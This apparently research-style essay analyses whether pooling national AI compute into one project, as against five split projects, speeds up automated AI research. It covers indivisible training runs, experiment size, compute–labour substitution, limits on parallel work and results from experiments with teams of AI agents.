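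The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models this process for two competing economic blocs. The leader starts with temporary advantages in the quality of its AI, in how widely it uses AI and in hardware. Each advantage tends to fade, partly because the follower can copy the leader, but each can also strengthen the others. Wider use gives the leader experience that improves its AI, better AI encourages wider use, and higher income pays for hardware.

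The gaps close if the leads fade faster than they are reinforced. Suppose that hardware is plentiful and that the leads in quality and use would each fade at a rate of 0.2 a year on their own. If each lead also adds to the other at a rate of 0.1, the follower catches up, because 0.1 × 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 0.2. If that rate is 0.3 instead, any initial lead keeps growing. When hardware is scarce, the leader stays ahead by spending its higher income on more of it. The gaps then widen if this spending, and what the leader learns from using the hardware, add to its leads faster than they fade.

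Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with parameter values drawn from wide ranges. The blocs converged in about a fifth of them, and in about half the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Of those extreme cases, 96 percent involved a technological lead that reinforced itself directly, and nearly all the rest depended on reinvestment in hardware. Lengthening the leader's initial advantage from three months to two years made the extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the blocs converged.

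The proportions are weak evidence of how likely these outcomes are, and Sytsma does not present the results as forecasts. Sytsma drew the strength of the technological feedback evenly from a range between −0.30 and 0.50, so a technological lead reinforced itself by assumption in about five-eighths of the simulations. The model is more useful for showing which conditions lead to each outcome than for its percentages.

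Within a single country, reinvestment matters mainly when the compute is split, since a pooled project already has all of it. If one of the five projects did well enough to raise its share from 20 units to 50, the pooled project would be only 1.7 times as fast as that project, instead of 3.3 times. A country that began with five equal projects could therefore end up with much of the speed of a pooled project, unless something kept the five shares equal.

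## Training runs and large experiments that cannot be divided

In the comparison so far, a project with a fifth of the chips can run a fifth as many experiments and a fifth as many AI researchers. Training a new model is different, because a model's capability depends on how much compute went into its own training run. If five projects each train a model on a fifth of the compute, each model will be weaker than one trained on all of it, and having five of them doesn't make up the difference.

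Cunningham and colleagues assign 4.5 index points to each doubling of training efficiency. They base this figure on studies of how capability rises with training compute, so it also applies to compute. At that rate, a training run one-fifth the size produces a model about 10 points worse, which is roughly two-thirds of the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

### A smaller run or fewer experiments

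Suppose the pooled project spends 10 of its 100 units of compute on final training, the run that produces the model it will use or release. If each split project also spends 10 percent of its 20 units on final training, its run gets 2 units. It can match the pooled project's current model only once better algorithms and data let 2 units do what 10 do now.

How long that takes depends on how fast training efficiency improves. One guess, from an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, is tenfold a year, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold. An older estimate is threefold a year, for pre-training alone (the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict a large body of text). The split project is about 0.7 years behind at tenfold a year and 1.5 years behind at threefold. Across the essay's range, the delay runs from about 0.4 years at fiftyfold to 2.3 years at twofold.

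This delay stays constant as long as every project improves its algorithms at the same steady pace. If automation made that pace ten times as fast, the delay would shrink to between four and eight weeks.

A split project could instead do a full-size training run, which would take 10 of its 20 units and leave 10 for research. If all five projects did this, the country would use 50 units to train five similar models and have 50 left for experiments (and, after automation, for running AI researchers), compared with 90 under a single pooled project. Each split project would have a ninth of the pooled project's research compute rather than a fifth. With the exponents used earlier, 0.43 for experiment compute and 0.32 for labour, the speed ratio for chips alone rises from 2.0 to 2.6 before automation and from 3.3 to 5.2 after it.

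The 10 percent figure is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024. Press reports of figures that OpenAI had shown investors imply that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training that year. Epoch AI estimated that the final training runs of the released models cost roughly $500 million. Most of this went to GPT-4.5, whose final run probably used between 40,000 and 100,000 chips for three to five and a half months. The middle of those ranges implies a cost of about $400 million.

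*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) repeats the exercise for two Chinese companies that had disclosed their compute spending before going public. The share was 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax. Excluding MiniMax's training runs for video models lowers its share to 12.2 percent, but this is an underestimate because the total still includes research on video.

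*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the chip time used to develop and train Olmo 3, an open family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. Of 8.3 million hours, 82.2 percent went to development and 17.8 percent to final runs, not counting chips that generated training data. The share for final runs varies widely across other projects. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) puts it below 4 percent for the speech model Moshi, or 15 percent for the language model inside it, and cites 31 percent for an older language model, BLOOM.

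These differences matter a good deal once a split project tries to match the full-size run.

| Share of compute on final training | Research compute left, pooled | Research compute left, five matching projects | Speed ratio after automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (about OpenAI's share) | 90 | 50 | 5.2 |
| 12.3% (Z.ai) | 87.7 | 38.5 | 6.2 |
| 17.8% (Olmo 3) | 82.2 | 11 | 15 |
| 22.6% (MiniMax) | 77.4 | matching is impossible | none |

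If the training run took Olmo 3's share of the compute, a split project that matched it would have almost nothing left for research. The table probably exaggerates the problem, because each share combines the runs of several models and a split project would need to match only the largest run. But the share could also grow. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company automating its research will spend up to 20 percent of its compute on training runs, 35 percent on experiments and only 5 to 10 percent on running its AI researchers.

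A company with plenty of chips also doesn't always want the largest training run it can do. OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each numbered generation of GPT until GPT-5, which, according to Epoch AI, used less than GPT-4.5. If a smaller run is sometimes the better choice even for a project with plenty of compute, a split project loses less by being limited to smaller runs than the table implies.

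### The model that does the research

While people do the research, a project with a weaker model mainly has a weaker product, but once research is automated, it also has weaker researchers. The 100 million AI researchers in the pooled project would all be copies of the model from the full-size run, whereas the 20 million in a split project would be copies of a model that scores 10 points lower.

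Cunningham and colleagues express such a difference in quality as a difference in numbers. Estimates derived from a 2023 study suggest that one more index point is worth about as much as 16 to 35 percent more compute for running researchers. Over 10 points, this compounds to 5 to 23 times as much compute. The pooled project also has five times as many chips, so it would have the equivalent of about 25 to 115 times as much research labour as a split project, and the speed ratio would rise from 3.3 to between 5.5 and 9.1.

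Those numbers are very rough. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the estimates are out of date and combine two studies that used different tasks and generations of models. A model from a larger training run also tends to take more compute to use, since developers usually increase the size of the model along with the amount of data. If it takes 2.2 times as much, as it would if both increased equally, the range falls to between 4.3 and 7.0. A split project that would be 7 times slower with a small run would do better with a full-size one, which would make it only 5.2 times slower.

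At a 10 percent share, the indivisible run plausibly raises the ratio after automation from 3.3 to between 4 and 5. This supports the claim even for a merger that moves the staff along with the chips, where constant exponents would otherwise leave the ratio at 3.3. People don't become better researchers when their employer trains a larger model, except through the help they get from AI agents. Commercial pressure might already force all five companies to train full-size models. The ratio before automation would then be about 4.3, which is still below 5.2.

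Treating higher quality as equivalent to extra copies may be wrong for some abilities, such as research taste, which is skill at choosing which experiments to run and learning from them. A thousand researchers who all favour unpromising ideas may not be able to replace one who recognises a good idea. The AI Futures Model therefore separates taste from labour. Coding labour and experiment compute determine how many experiments a project runs, and taste determines how much the project learns from each one. The model multiplies the two, so a project with 50 percent better taste progresses 50 percent faster with the same experiments. As developers train more capable models, the AI systems' taste improves and eventually exceeds that of the human researchers.

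Research taste is especially valuable after automation, when extra AI coders add little but better choices still bring their full benefit. If taste improves with the size of the training run, the pooled project keeps an advantage that a project with only a share of the compute can't offset by running more copies of its AI.

It is unclear how much research taste improves with model size. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, and another that found weaknesses in both taste and execution. Taste might also depend more on what a model practises after pre-training than on the size of its pre-training run. In that case, a project with only a share of the compute could train a modest-sized model with excellent taste.

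### Whether useful experiments have to be large

Experiments may also be partly indivisible. If a test gives useful results only when it is nearly as large as the final run, progress depends on how many tests of that size a project has the compute to run.

Suppose each experiment needs a tenth of the compute of the training run it informs. A pooled project with 100 units of compute that uses 10 on its training run has 90 left, enough for 90 experiments at 1 unit each. A split project with 20 units that uses 2 on its training run has 18 left, also enough for 90 experiments, at 0.2 units each. It learns just as much, though about smaller models. If it instead uses 10 units on its training run, to match the pooled project, it has enough left for only 10 experiments.

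On this premise, the pooled project can run five times as many experiments as each separate project only if it keeps its final training run as small as theirs. If it uses its extra compute to train a bigger model, it can't run more experiments than they can.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested the premise indirectly, by looking at what AI companies buy. When researchers become more expensive relative to compute, a company that can replace one with the other will shift heavily towards compute. A company that needs the two in fixed proportions will hardly change its mix. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures the size of the shift, and Whitfill and Wu estimate it from

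ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/r)

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the average wage and r is the price of compute. If σ is 2, a 1 percent rise in the relative price of researchers (w/r) leads to a 2 percent rise in compute per researcher (K/H). When σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, so clever researchers can make up for missing experiments. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and when it is 0, additional researchers are useless without additional compute.

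The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In the baseline model, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research compute and labour is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes them strong substitutes. The second model replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, calculated by dividing research compute by the compute of the company's training runs. Here σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so experiments and labour look like almost perfect complements.

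The same purchases support both results because, relative to researchers, compute became far cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Companies bought so much compute that labour's share of spending fell, as one would expect if compute and labour were substitutes. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive because training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, as one would expect if they couldn't do without them.

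If the second model is right, an automated project with plenty of AI researchers progresses only as fast as its near-frontier experiments allow. A split project that matched the full-size training run could do only a ninth as many of these experiments as the pooled project, so the pooled project could progress up to nine times as fast. If the split project kept to a training run of 2 units, its algorithms could improve as quickly as the pooled project's, but its model would be smaller.

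Neither result deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always spent a third as much on it as on training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu later estimated that 90 percent of OpenAI's compute went outside the final runs, which suggests a ratio of research to training nearer nine to one. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't bias σ if the true ratio had been constant, but nobody knows whether it was. If it varied, the second model is affected most, because the assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wages are guesses. Whitfill and Wu do point out that if the baseline were correct, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed σ, which counts somewhat in favour of the second model. Cunningham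 and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

The second model also has a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from small tests. If an experiment at a thousandth of full scale is as informative as a full-size one, a project can run a thousand times as many. As long as this factor stays constant, it doesn't affect the estimate of σ. But AI researchers might change it, since better researchers could be better at predicting how an idea will behave at a larger scale.

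### Improvements that pay off only at scale

Training the same algorithms at several sizes gives more direct evidence about what small experiments miss. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this for language-model innovations from 2012 to 2023. They removed innovations from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than half. Even after adding published estimates for innovations they didn't test, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency at small scale. An earlier estimate for the whole period was 22,000-fold.

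They found that much of the missing progress came from the change from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, the type behind today's language models. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute of notable models in 2023, they estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold from all the innovations they count. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain comes from the transformer and the corrected balance between model size and training data.

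These eleven-year totals are equivalent to about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.1-fold a year at the 2023 scale. (Cunningham and colleagues summarise the second figure as 2.5-fold.) A project that can't enlarge its runs might therefore wait longer than the efficiency figures above imply. At 2.1-fold a year, it would need 2.2 years to make up for a run one-fifth the size, and at 1.5-fold it would need four. These rates leave out improvements in training after 2023, including the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models, so they are probably too low for current systems.

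Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have gained more from new algorithms than small ones. Their figures imply that the transformer's efficiency gain grows by about 63 percent when compute grows fourfold. A similar future discovery would then give the pooled project's run an efficiency gain about 1.7 times as large as that of a run one-fifth the size.

They also suggest that small experiments can make an important idea look unremarkable. Only one of their two main examples supports this. The transformer was already well ahead in their smallest runs, and its lead visibly grew as the runs got bigger, so a researcher with few chips could have predicted that it would win. But small experiments did mislead people about the balance between model size and data. Researchers at first recommended too little data for large models, partly because they had derived their rule from small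 ones, and a later study corrected it.

The extrapolation is long, since the largest LSTM run used roughly 100,000 times less compute than the models to which the result is applied. The Epoch AI essay describes the evidence as suggestive but not conclusive. It notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and that better data may explain this more easily than algorithms that need scale can.

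Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports a similar study by a University of Chicago team. The team sorted published improvements by whether they help at every size or mainly in large models, then tested some on a language model with 165 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Together, three improvements that work at every size gave a 3.5-fold gain. They were layer normalization, which keeps signals inside the network in a stable range; rotary embeddings, which encode each word's position; and FlashAttention, a faster way to do one of the transformer's main calculations.

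Published gains from improvements that depend on scale range from 10-fold to 50-fold or more, and Josephson thinks these improvements may account for about 99 percent of the cumulative gain. Nearly all of them are the transformer or its derivatives, so the figure reflects one historic discovery more than a typical one. The team also relied on the literature to classify many improvements, without testing them at several sizes. One of its examples is multi-query attention, which saves memory. Developers saw little use for it in the small models of 2019 and adopted it later, when memory had become a constraint.

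According to Josephson, Davidson replies that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Davidson argues that if they couldn't, algorithmic progress should have slowed as frontier runs grew and the world could do fewer of them, and it hasn't. Josephson answers that leading laboratories now call an experiment small when it uses dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, far more than most researchers can get. He thinks experiments of that size are probably enough to identify the important improvements without constant frontier-scale runs.

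The two therefore agree that a project can learn a lot from runs well below the frontier, but they differ over how far below. Extrapolation from small runs does sometimes fail. The Epoch AI essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". But a project can catch a false positive of this kind with one larger test, whereas an idea that looks bad in small tests may never get a larger one.

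The evidence is less worrying for a country with five projects than for one with five hundred. Gundlach and colleagues compare runs that differ by factors of thousands or more, and Josephson is mainly concerned with groups with hardly any chips. A split project's ordinary final run is already one-fifth the size of the pooled project's. The split project would have no way of spotting an idea only if the idea were useless at 2 units and excellent at 10, and neither study found a change that abrupt. Split projects are limited more by how many large tests they can run than by how large those tests can be, particularly after automation, when AI researchers would produce many more ideas that need testing.

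### Pooling only pre-training

If the main loss from splitting compute comes from the largest runs, a country could pool those and leave the rest divided. One proposal would create a single national project to pre-train models, assess their safety, and do the further training needed to make AI research agents for its own use. More than five companies would then adapt the shared model, build products on it and sell access to it. Only the national project could increase the compute used for pre-training. The proposal is meant to limit the power of a single project, but it would also affect the speed of AI progress.

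Olmo 3 shows how compute might be distributed across the stages of training. Its two variants, one that follows instructions directly and one that reasons at length first, branch off from the same base model. For the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters, training the base took about 1.1 million hours of chip time, and the extra training for the reasoning variant took less than a tenth of that. The later stages needed a lot of experimentation, and development took over 91 percent of their compute, compared with 68.5 percent for pre-training. A company with a fifth of the chips could do its own final runs in those stages and split the experiments into small pieces.

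In the example, if the five projects shared one run of 10 units instead of each doing a full-size run, 90 units would be left for research rather than 50. Divided equally, that would give each project 18 units, and each would have the same underlying model as a fully pooled project. The speed ratio after automation would fall from 5.2 back to 3.3.

But the national project would need some of that compute for its own research. Suppose it kept 40 units, as much as a fully pooled project would have spent on pre-training research. Pre-training would then improve as fast as under full pooling. Each company would have 10 units for the later stages, compared with 50 in a fully pooled project, so work on those stages would go 3.3 times slower in each company. The country would lose little speed by keeping its companies separate if the remaining improvements mostly come from better pre-training, and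 more if they mostly come from the later stages.

Reinforcement learning could make the arrangement less useful. It already took about 17 percent of Olmo 3's compute, mostly because the models had to generate long answers to learn from, and Morrison and colleagues expect its share to grow. If the best models eventually need reinforcement learning runs as large as their pre-training runs, each company will again have to choose between a smaller run and fewer experiments, even with a base model from the national project.

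## How much research can be done at the same time

A pooled project can run five times as many AI researchers and experiments at the same time as each split project. The speed ratios so far assume that adding researchers and experiments always helps. With an exponent of 0.32 on research labour, doubling the number of researchers speeds up research by about 25 percent, whether a project grows from 1,000 to 2,000 or from 50 million to 100 million. But there may be a ceiling beyond which more researchers add nothing. A ceiling in the millions wouldn't affect today's companies, which have a few thousand researchers, but it could remove much of what a pooled project gains from its size.

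### A ceiling that better methods can raise

Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that there is a limit to how much research a project can do at the same time. He reasons that a factory with twice the inputs can at least double its output by doing the same things twice, but a research team gains nothing from making the same discovery twice. Extra researchers therefore help only if the project can divide the work into different useful tasks, carry them out at the same time and combine the results. He calls the means of doing this parallelization technology. One example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that one research project can use more compute at once.

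If R is the raw research input and P is the amount that current methods can put to use at the same time, then

effective research input = the smaller of R and P

Trammell illustrates this with engineers trying to make a factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. They have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds. No number of extra engineers will double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. But an accurate simulator of the production line would raise P by letting them test many changes at once. Better robots might also make rebuilding the factory much quicker. So the ceiling on progress depends on today's tools and need not be permanent.

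A project also can't avoid the problem by testing every possible model at once. Even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model were a single bit, there would be 2^(10 trillion) models, far too many to store, let alone test.

Trammell thinks technological progress has usually been limited more by research input (R) than by how much of it can be used at once (P). Automation could change this by making R grow extremely fast. If P grows at least as fast as R, the usual analysis of the feedback loop still holds. If P grows more slowly than R but faster than the technology itself, progress still explodes, but takes longer to do so. If P grows only fast enough to keep growth exponential, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

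The effect of pooling depends on where P lies relative to the size of the projects. Suppose again that a split project can run 20 million AI researchers and the pooled project 100 million. The table gives the speed ratio after automation for several ceilings, using exponents of 0.43 for experiment compute and 0.32 for labour. In the middle column, only researchers have a ceiling, so extra chips still add experiments. In the last column, which is closer to Trammell's model, extra experiments also stop helping at the same point.

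| Researchers a project can use at once | Ceiling on researchers only | Ceiling on researchers and experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million or fewer | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 40 million | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 60 million | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 100 million or more | 3.3 | 3.3 |

If the ceiling on parallel work applies to everything and a fifth of the chips is enough to reach it, pooling doesn't speed up research. If the ceiling applies only to researchers, pooling still makes research twice as fast, but pooling chips did that before automation too. A pooled project at the ceiling would presumably move chips from surplus researchers to experiments, which could make research at most 2.4 times as fast. Automation would then add little to the advantage of pooling chips, and it would reduce the advantage of merging staff as well as chips, which made research 3.3 times as fast before automation.

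The ratio could also change over time. If R grows faster than P, the pooled project reaches the ceiling first, and the split project reaches it after its research input has grown another fivefold relative to the ceiling. From then on, both take the same time to get from one level of technology to the next, so the pooled project keeps any lead in calendar time it has built up but can't extend it.

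Trammell does expect AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without training. So he thinks the switch from people to AI could cause a large one-time jump in P. Nobody knows whether that jump would raise the ceiling above 20 million researchers, or above 100 million.

### Steps that have to wait for one another

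One limit on how much research can be done at the same time is serial depth, the number of steps a project has to take one after another because each needs the result of the last. If a discovery requires ten week-long experiments in a row, it takes ten weeks no matter how many chips of the same speed the project has. More chips only let the project work through more such chains at the same time. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that some problems need dependent steps that more parallel computing can't replace.

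Training a model also has serial depth, because each adjustment to the model starts from the result of the previous one. Developers can speed up an adjustment by spreading it over more chips, but only up to a point. For example, a five-year training run on 50,000 chips uses as much compute as a run of about five weeks on 2.5 million chips, but developers with the larger number of chips might not be able to finish the same training in five weeks. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* names the months it could take to train each new generation of AI as a major obstacle to very fast progress. Pooling compute lets a project run more experiments, but may do little to shorten training.

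This could mean that automation makes pooling less valuable, rather than more. Suppose a split project needs nine months of research and then a three-month training run to produce each new generation of models. Before automation, pooling the chips makes the research twice as fast, so the pooled project takes 7.5 months instead of 12, which is 1.6 times as fast overall. Now suppose automation makes the split project's research ten times as fast, so that it needs 0.9 months of research and three months of training. The pooled project does its research 3.3 times as fast as the split project, in about eight days, but its training run still takes three months, so it is only 1.2 times as fast overall.

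The example exaggerates the effect, since a project can keep doing research while a model trains. Projects that can do nine months of research in four weeks would probably also shorten their three-month training runs. If both projects cut the run to about a week, the pooled project would be a little more than twice as fast, and the claim would hold again. Whether they could do this without producing much weaker models depends on how many chips can usefully work on one run.

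### Slow and fast companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland use three imaginary companies to examine the limits on parallel work. The companies have the same total compute, equivalent to 10 million H100 chips running for a year, but differ in how much time they have to use it and in who works for them.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
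|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | none above the median | as at a leading AI company | all world-class |

NormalCorp resembles a future AI company. AutomatedCorp is the same company after automation, when its AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people and so do 50 years of work in one. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match everything SlowCorp achieved in at most a tenth of its year. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, or larger, so they expect AutomatedCorp to be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and probably about 20 times. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to do badly but automation to change little has to explain why more and faster labour would stop helping at about the level of today's human researchers.

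One possible explanation is that a company can have too many people for its chips. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat, where a hundredth of the water would ruin the crop but a hundred times the water would hardly improve it. They doubt that having too few chips per person matters much, because the compute used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without the field running into such a bottleneck. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objects that the bottleneck may be the number of experiments near the largest scale, which did not grow in that time. Whitfill and Wu found some support for this possibility in the companies' spending.

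The thought experiment also includes a parallelization penalty that gets harsher as a company grows. Greenblatt and Lifland's numbers imply an exponent of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 workers and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000, so the fiftyfold increase in staff helps about as much as the fivefold increase before it. These numbers don't set a limit on the gains from adding workers, but if the exponent keeps falling, going from 20 million researchers to 100 million might help very little.

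Much of the argument about the three companies is over how discoveries depend on one another. One commenter described it as a clash of intuitions about whether research is a deep, narrow tree or a wide one. Suppose a capability requires 100 more discoveries, each takes one team a month, and nobody can start on one level of the tree before finishing the previous level. A split project has four teams and a pooled project has 20. If the tree is deep and narrow, with 50 levels of two discoveries, both projects need 50 months. If it is wide, with five levels of 20, the pooled project needs five months and the split project needs 25.

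Suppose automation gives each project ten times as many teams. The split project can then work on a whole level of the wide tree at once, so it also finishes in five months, and the pooled project, which had been five times as fast, loses its advantage. A tree is wide or narrow only relative to the number of teams, so one that is wide for a human company might be narrow for a company with 20 million AI researchers. One participant in the discussion replied that toy models of trees would add little to looking at how much AI research already happens in parallel.

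### More researchers or faster ones

AutomatedCorp has more researchers than NormalCorp, and they also work faster, but a penalty for working in parallel shouldn't apply to speed. A reader raised this objection to Davidson's earlier forecasting model, which applies its penalty to research effort as a whole. The reader asked why there should be any penalty if AI took over the coding and the same researchers then worked twice as fast, since no more of the work would be happening in parallel.

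The objection seems right, and it makes a large difference. With a harsh penalty exponent of 0.4, fifty times as many researchers achieve only as much as the original ones would if they worked about five times as fast. AutomatedCorp's researchers work fifty times as fast, so they achieve far more. But pooling doesn't create this advantage, because each copy in a split project can think just as fast.

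A pooled project could try to use its extra chips to run the same 20 million researchers faster, instead of running 100 million. With the poll-based exponents and a penalty of 0.5, five times the chips give a speed ratio of 3.1 after automation if the project runs more copies, but would give 5.0 if it could make each copy five times as fast. The harsher the penalty, the more the project would gain from faster copies. But there is a limit to how much extra chips can speed up one copy, because a language model produces each token only after the ones before it.

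### Crowding inside a project or across the field

Splitting the compute reduces crowding only if the crowding happens inside a project. If 100 million researchers in one organisation get in each other's way, five organisations of 20 million may waste less effort. But if the field has only a few promising ideas and everyone pursues them, five projects will pursue the same ones. They might waste even more effort than a single project, because they can't see each other's results.

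Kannegieter, who reviewed Davidson's model, thinks the second problem is worse for technologies that are very lucrative or matter for national security, because every actor wants to win them. He accepts that AI is not unique in this. This duplication makes the country as a whole less productive, but it doesn't slow individual projects, because a company still makes progress when it discovers something its rival is keeping secret.

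Studies of whole fields tend to mix the two kinds of crowding, and may also pick up effects unrelated to crowding. When a field grows quickly, salaries rise and the average new researcher is less able, so spending buys less progress. Davidson pointed this out when defending his relatively mild penalty, adding that copies of an AI don't become less able as their number increases. If some of the measured penalty comes from outside the project, the penalty inside it is milder, and pooling more useful, than the measurements suggest.

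Some evidence suggests that AI agents' work overlaps even in very small groups. *Athanor* (2026) describes four agents that spent 104 hours finding a way to turn a raw language model into a useful assistant. Their assistant matched the version released by the model's developer, but the agents converged early on one approach.

### Growing a team of agents on one problem

Trammell says that researchers have barely studied how far AI research can run in parallel, and he proposes an experiment. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model called NanoGPT cheaper to train, and measure how far each group gets in a fixed time. This would show at what group size extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in the way, and whether better coordination tools change that size. Fixing the time helps separate the inefficiency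 of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding improvements as research goes on. The paper behind his report, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, also suggests checking which past improvements to NanoGPT people could have found at the same time and which depended on earlier ones.

Several research teams published experiments of roughly this kind in 2026. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested groups of agents on 30 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. Each agent had its own chip and could build on the others' solutions. The scores are the average percentage of human competitors that the agents would have beaten.

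| Agents | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Four agents did as well in three hours as one agent did in 24, an eightfold speed-up from four times the chips. Doubling the agents to eight added almost nothing. Higher scores were still possible, since eight agents using a newer model scored 81.5 after 24 hours.

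Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to these results in which each extra agent helps, but by less than the one before. It implies that going from four agents to eight adds about four points at 24 hours, but the measured gain is 0.6. The standard errors are between three and four points, too large to tell whether the gains shrink gradually or hit a ceiling. Sharing work made a clear difference. Eight agents that couldn't see each other's work scored only 65.2 after 72 hours, about the same as one agent.

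Two studies had agents work on nanochat, where the task is to train a small language model, which is similar to Trammell's own example. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports that running four separate agents in parallel helped on three of four tasks, but not on nanochat. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents working on nanochat organised themselves into three teams, one each for the model's architecture, the training schedule and the optimizer (the method that adjusts the parameters). They found seven improvements in different parts of the program, and the paper says they did better than a single agent because the teams worked in parallel. If both results hold up, the number of agents that can usefully work on this problem depends on how they divide it, as Trammell's argument would predict.

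The largest groups of agents have worked on tasks that are easier to divide. In *Agensh* (2026), agents had six hours to reproduce pandoc, an existing document converter. One agent's version passed 33.9 percent of the tests, 128 agents reached 50.9 percent and 1,024 agents reached 55.1 percent. Each doubling added about 2.4 points up to 128 agents and about 1.4 points after that, so the gain from adding agents seems to shrink gradually. But reproducing a program differs from research because the agents know exactly what they are trying to build. Also, 20 million researchers would be about 20,000 times as many as the largest of these groups.

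The need to do steps one after another does not seem to have been the main limit in these experiments. Hambardzumyan and colleagues' eight agents finished 7.5 points ahead of a single agent that was given eight times as long, with the same total chip time. *ENPIRE* (2026) reports that adding more pairs of agents and robots greatly shortened the search for a good way to control the robots, even though each physical trial takes real time. However, these experiments are short, and none involves a training run of several months.

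Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of pooling compute against splitting it, in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They gave agents 12 hours on tasks that a program can score, such as speeding up code for AI chips or writing formal proofs. The agents in a team shared a forum, and a team's score was its best solution. They tried large teams on four tasks, and on all four the score fell when the team grew from 64 to 100 agents. Ten separate teams of ten also beat one team of 100 on all four tasks, by 8 to 30 percent.

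The evidence on large teams is limited. Each team size above ten had between one and five runs per task. In the two largest teams, the forum's index listed only the newest and unread posts, which may have made it harder to build on older work.

The result also doesn't favour separate companies, because a pooled project could organise its agents into ten teams too. On one task, classifying the nodes of a network, teams of ten agents scored 79.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 8.5. If scores follow a normal distribution, as they roughly do on this task, a pooled project with 100 agents can expect about 92 from the best of its ten teams. If the agents are split equally among five projects, each project can expect about 84 from the better of its two teams, but the best score across all five should still be about 92.

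In a single round, then, a project that pooled these agents would do no better than the most successful split project. In the next round, though, the pooled project could start all ten teams from the best solution, while four of the five split projects would have to continue from a worse one unless they learned what the winner had done.

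## Whether copies of an AI avoid the costs of large organisations

Software companies have the same trouble with people that Wang and colleagues had with their largest teams of agents. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, concluded in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

Whether AI copies avoid these costs matters most for a full merger. With the exponents used earlier, the merger's speed ratio is 3.3 both before and after automation. The ratio after automation would be higher if AI copies lost less than people do as their organisation grows.

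### Why large organisations of people slow down

Brooks gave three reasons. Newcomers need training, which takes up the time of people who already know the project. Some tasks can't be split, so extra people don't finish them any sooner. And people working on connected parts of a program have to talk to each other. A group of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so ten people form 45 pairs and 100 people form 4,950. If every pair needed half an hour a week to coordinate, each member of the team of ten would spend 4.5 hours a week on it, while each member of the team of 100 would need almost 50, which would leave no time for other work.

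Organisations deal with this by adding managers. If people report only to a manager, the number of links grows in proportion to the staff rather than to its square. But managers have to summarise what they hear, and every summary leaves something out. The economist Oliver Williamson based a model of firm size on this loss in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). In his model, each level of management achieves only a fixed fraction of what the level above intended, so every extra level lowers each worker's useful output by the same percentage.

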